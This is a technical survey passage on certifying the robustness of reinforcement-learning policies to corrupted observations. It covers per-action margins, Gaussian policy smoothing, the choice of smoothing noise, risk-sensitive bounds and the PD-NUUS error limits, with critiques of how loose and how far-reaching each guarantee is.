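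### Why a list of passes sets no minimum

Passing tests with several noise formats doesn't limit how badly a policy can do under another. Chen and colleagues tested an unhardened policy with a clean return of 3548 by adding a constant error to one of Hopper's 11 coordinates at a time. An error of 0.4 in the body's angle left the return at 3584, but the same error in the body's rotation speed cut the return to 415. Results at one error size don't carry over to another either. With an error of 0.2 in the rotation speed, the return was still 3396, but at 0.3 it was 1627.

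Statistics can help only if the tester draws the formats at random from a defined population. Even then, a policy that passes on all four formats tested could still fail on up to 53% of that population, at 95% confidence. Researchers normally choose formats by hand, so even this weak limit doesn't apply.

Image classification gives a further reason for caution. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that stronger attacks later broke most defences that lacked a proof of robustness.

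### Certifying each action

Nie and colleagues certify actions one step at a time. Their network scores every available action and is designed so that an observation error of at most ε in each coordinate changes each score by at most ε. The gap between the top two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε. If the gap is larger than 2ε, no such error changes the chosen action.

The agent can check this during deployment without knowing the true state. If the gap at the corrupted reading exceeds 2ε, every state within ε of that reading leads to the same action. But one step with a smaller gap breaks the guarantee for the whole episode, even if a wrong action at that step would do no harm.

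### Certifying the return by adding noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward of an episode instead, so some actions may change. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before acting on it. The adversary has a budget B for the whole episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

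where ‖εₜ‖ is the Euclidean length of its error at step t. Suppose the smoothed policy reaches some total reward with probability p when there is no adversary. Under any adversary within the budget, it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 99%, the guarantee is 91% for B = σ, 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ.

The formula resembles the certificate for classifiers by Cohen and colleagues, but their proof doesn't apply directly. An adversary can watch the agent's actions, infer something about the noise the agent has added, and adjust its later errors. The proof deals with this in three steps:

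1. A randomised adversary is no stronger than the best of the deterministic adversaries it chooses among, so it is enough to consider deterministic ones.
2. Once the history up to a given step is fixed, the worst effect of an error depends only on its length, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. One can therefore move the whole budget into the first coordinate of the first observation without making the worst case any milder.
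3. What remains is a comparison between two Gaussians a distance B apart, which gives the formula.

The guarantee holds for every policy and environment, and for adversaries that know the state and everything that has happened so far, as long as they don't know the noise the agent is about to add. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the bound is exact, so a tighter bound would need further assumptions. Attacking only the first observation is not necessarily the best strategy against a particular policy.

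Applying the formula to each reward level gives a lower bound on the average reward. If a policy always earns at least 50 and earns 100 in 90% of episodes, its average is at least 95. With B = σ, the guaranteed chance of earning 100 drops to 61%, while the chance of earning at least 50 stays at 100%, so the average is at least 80.5.

Kumar and colleagues trained their agents with the same kind of noise and estimated the bounds from 10,000 episodes. In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed return exceeded what undefended agents earned under attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than their guaranteed return, though the attack may have been weak.

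The main limitation is episode length. An error of ε in each of d coordinates at all T steps uses a budget of ε√(dT). For Hopper, an error of 0.075 in each of 11 coordinates over 1,000 steps uses a budget of 7.9. To get the guarantee for B = σ, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, and few policies could work with such noisy readings. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

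### Which noise suits which adversary?

The best noise for smoothing depends on the norm used to measure the adversary's error. The ℓ₁ norm adds the absolute errors in all coordinates, the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute error in any coordinate. Yang and colleagues prove that, in a certain sense, the best noise for each norm has contours of a particular shape, which is a sphere for ℓ₂, as with Gaussian noise, and a cube for ℓ₁, as with uniform noise.

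If a classifier gives the right answer with probability ρ under independent noise in each coordinate, its certified ℓ₁ radius is the quantile of the noise at ρ. This radius is the largest total error that can't change the smoothed answer. The formula covers all three standard noise shapes, and the table gives the radius for a standard deviation of 1.

| ρ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
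| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Laplace noise gives the largest radius when the classifier is almost always right, but uniform noise did better in practice. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing with uniform noise certified correct answers for 55% of images at an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5, compared with 48% for an earlier method using Laplace noise. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. One likely reason is that few images reach a very high ρ when the noise is strong.

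The smoothing noise therefore needn't resemble the noise expected from the sensor, so a designer who expects Laplace errors has no particular reason to smooth with Laplace noise. These results also cover only single decisions. The proof for whole episodes relies on a property of Gaussian noise, so the ℓ₁ formula doesn't automatically extend to an agent smoothed with uniform or Laplace noise.

Smoothing is poorly suited to the most common perturbation limit in this literature, the ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each coordinate separately. Yang and colleagues prove that methods using only the probabilities of the answers under noise can't certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For an 84 × 84-pixel Atari image, that scale is 84 times smaller than for a single pixel.

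### A certificate for a risk-averse score

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also assumes a total budget and, following Kumar and colleagues, places all of it in the first coordinate of the first error. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends its method from the average return to a score that penalises variation,

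(1/β) · log E[exp(β × return)],

with β below zero. For normally distributed returns, this equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. A mean of 10 with a variance of 25 scores 7.5 when β = −0.2.

Searching over all adversaries is too hard, so the method searches over a larger but simpler set. For an ℓ₁ budget ε, this set contains every distribution of episodes within a total variation distance of 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 from the clean one. The search then reduces to optimising over two numbers, using simulated episodes and a 99% confidence limit.

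The paper trained agents at several values of β and tested them on Lunar Lander, CartPole and the machine-repair problem. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered the bounds again. On Lunar Lander with a risk-neutral score, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and dropped at −0.8. The paper plots the bounds as curves without printing their values, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

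The results at large budgets are also somewhat suspect. On Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and ε went up to 1. The total variation limit is 0.68 at ε = 0.1 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2. Beyond that, the set contains almost every distribution of episodes, and the ℓ₁ bound depends mostly on the policy's worst returns. Risk-averse training raises the worst returns, which may be why it helped most at large budgets. If so, the gain is weak evidence of how the policy handles corrupted observations.

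The derivation assumes that the adversary corrupts only the first observation. For ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ budgets, the theorem by Kumar and colleagues shows that the same limits still hold when the adversary attacks throughout the episode. But the paper states its method for every ℓₚ norm with finite p. When p is above 2, spreading a fixed budget over many steps increases the total Euclidean length of the errors, so a bound based only on the first step may be too high.

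### Error limits fitted to the policy

Chen and colleagues' method, PD-NUUS, takes a trained policy and a tolerated loss in discounted return, and estimates how large the errors in each coordinate can be without exceeding that loss. The limits vary by state and are smaller for coordinates where an error would reduce the return more. To calculate them, the method approximates the policy's response to small errors and adds a penalty for errors that change the policy's actions a lot.

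The tests covered four training methods, three robots and four tolerances, for 48 settings in all. In 37 of these settings, the largest loss under four kinds of attack stayed within the tolerance. In the worst failures, the loss was 128 against a tolerance of 40. An untried attack could cause a larger loss, so these limits are estimates, not guarantees.

The paper proves a bound on how far the loss can exceed the tolerance, but the bound is far too loose to use. Even if no action's value differs from the policy's average by more than 1, the bound is about 2 million at the strongest penalty in the experiments, while the Hopper policy with that penalty had a clean discounted return of 256.

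The discounted return can also hide a failure. For that Hopper policy, the attack at a tolerance of 40 lowered the discounted return by only 12% but the total reward by 63%. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, everything after step 300 contributes less than 5% of the discounted return, so a robot that falls at that point still appears to pass.

The method is more promising as a diagnostic tool. It can identify the coordinates in which a policy is vulnerable, so a tester can target them in the next transfer test.

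### Extending a bounded guarantee to Gaussian and Laplace noise

None of these guarantees directly covers Gaussian or Laplace errors from a sensor, because they all assume a limit on the size of the error. In smoothing, the agent itself adds the Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues also use bounded errors but offer no usable guarantee even for those.

The correction used with the minimax argument can still extend a guarantee for bounded errors to a finite episode in which some errors may exceed the bound. It subtracts δ·J_max from the certified return, where δ is the probability that at least one error in the episode exceeds the bound. With d coordinates, T steps and a probability q that a single error exceeds the bound, δ is at most dTq, even if the errors depend on one another.

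CartPole has four coordinates. For a certificate that covers errors of up to 0.1 in each, the table gives the largest standard deviation of sensor noise that keeps δ at or below 1%.

| Steps | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

The shape of the noise matters more here than the length of the episode. A 400-fold increase in length lowers the limit for Gaussian noise by only about a quarter. With discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, large errors reduce the guaranteed return by at most dq/(1 − γ)², even if the episode never ends. For γ = 0.99 and the noise in the 500-step row, this bound is 0.2 out of a possible return of 100.

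For smoothing, the total length of the errors matters, and it depends mostly on their variance. Over 500 steps of CartPole with B = σ = 0.2, the sensor noise may have a standard deviation of 0.0043 if it is Gaussian and 0.0042 if it is Laplace. These limits are very strict for an agent that already works with added noise of 0.2, because the certificate is calculated as if an adversary had chosen the random errors. If the sensor's noise is independent and Gaussian with a known standard deviation s below σ, the agent can add noise with variance σ² − s² instead of σ². The total noise is then the same as before, so the original guarantee holds in full.

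The extension fails when the noise is large. To keep δ at 1% over 25 steps of the steered Laplace noise that He and colleagues used, a certificate would have to cover errors of about 8.3 even in a single coordinate, roughly four times the width of the area where the agents start. A policy whose actions stayed the same under errors that large could hardly respond to the agent's position.
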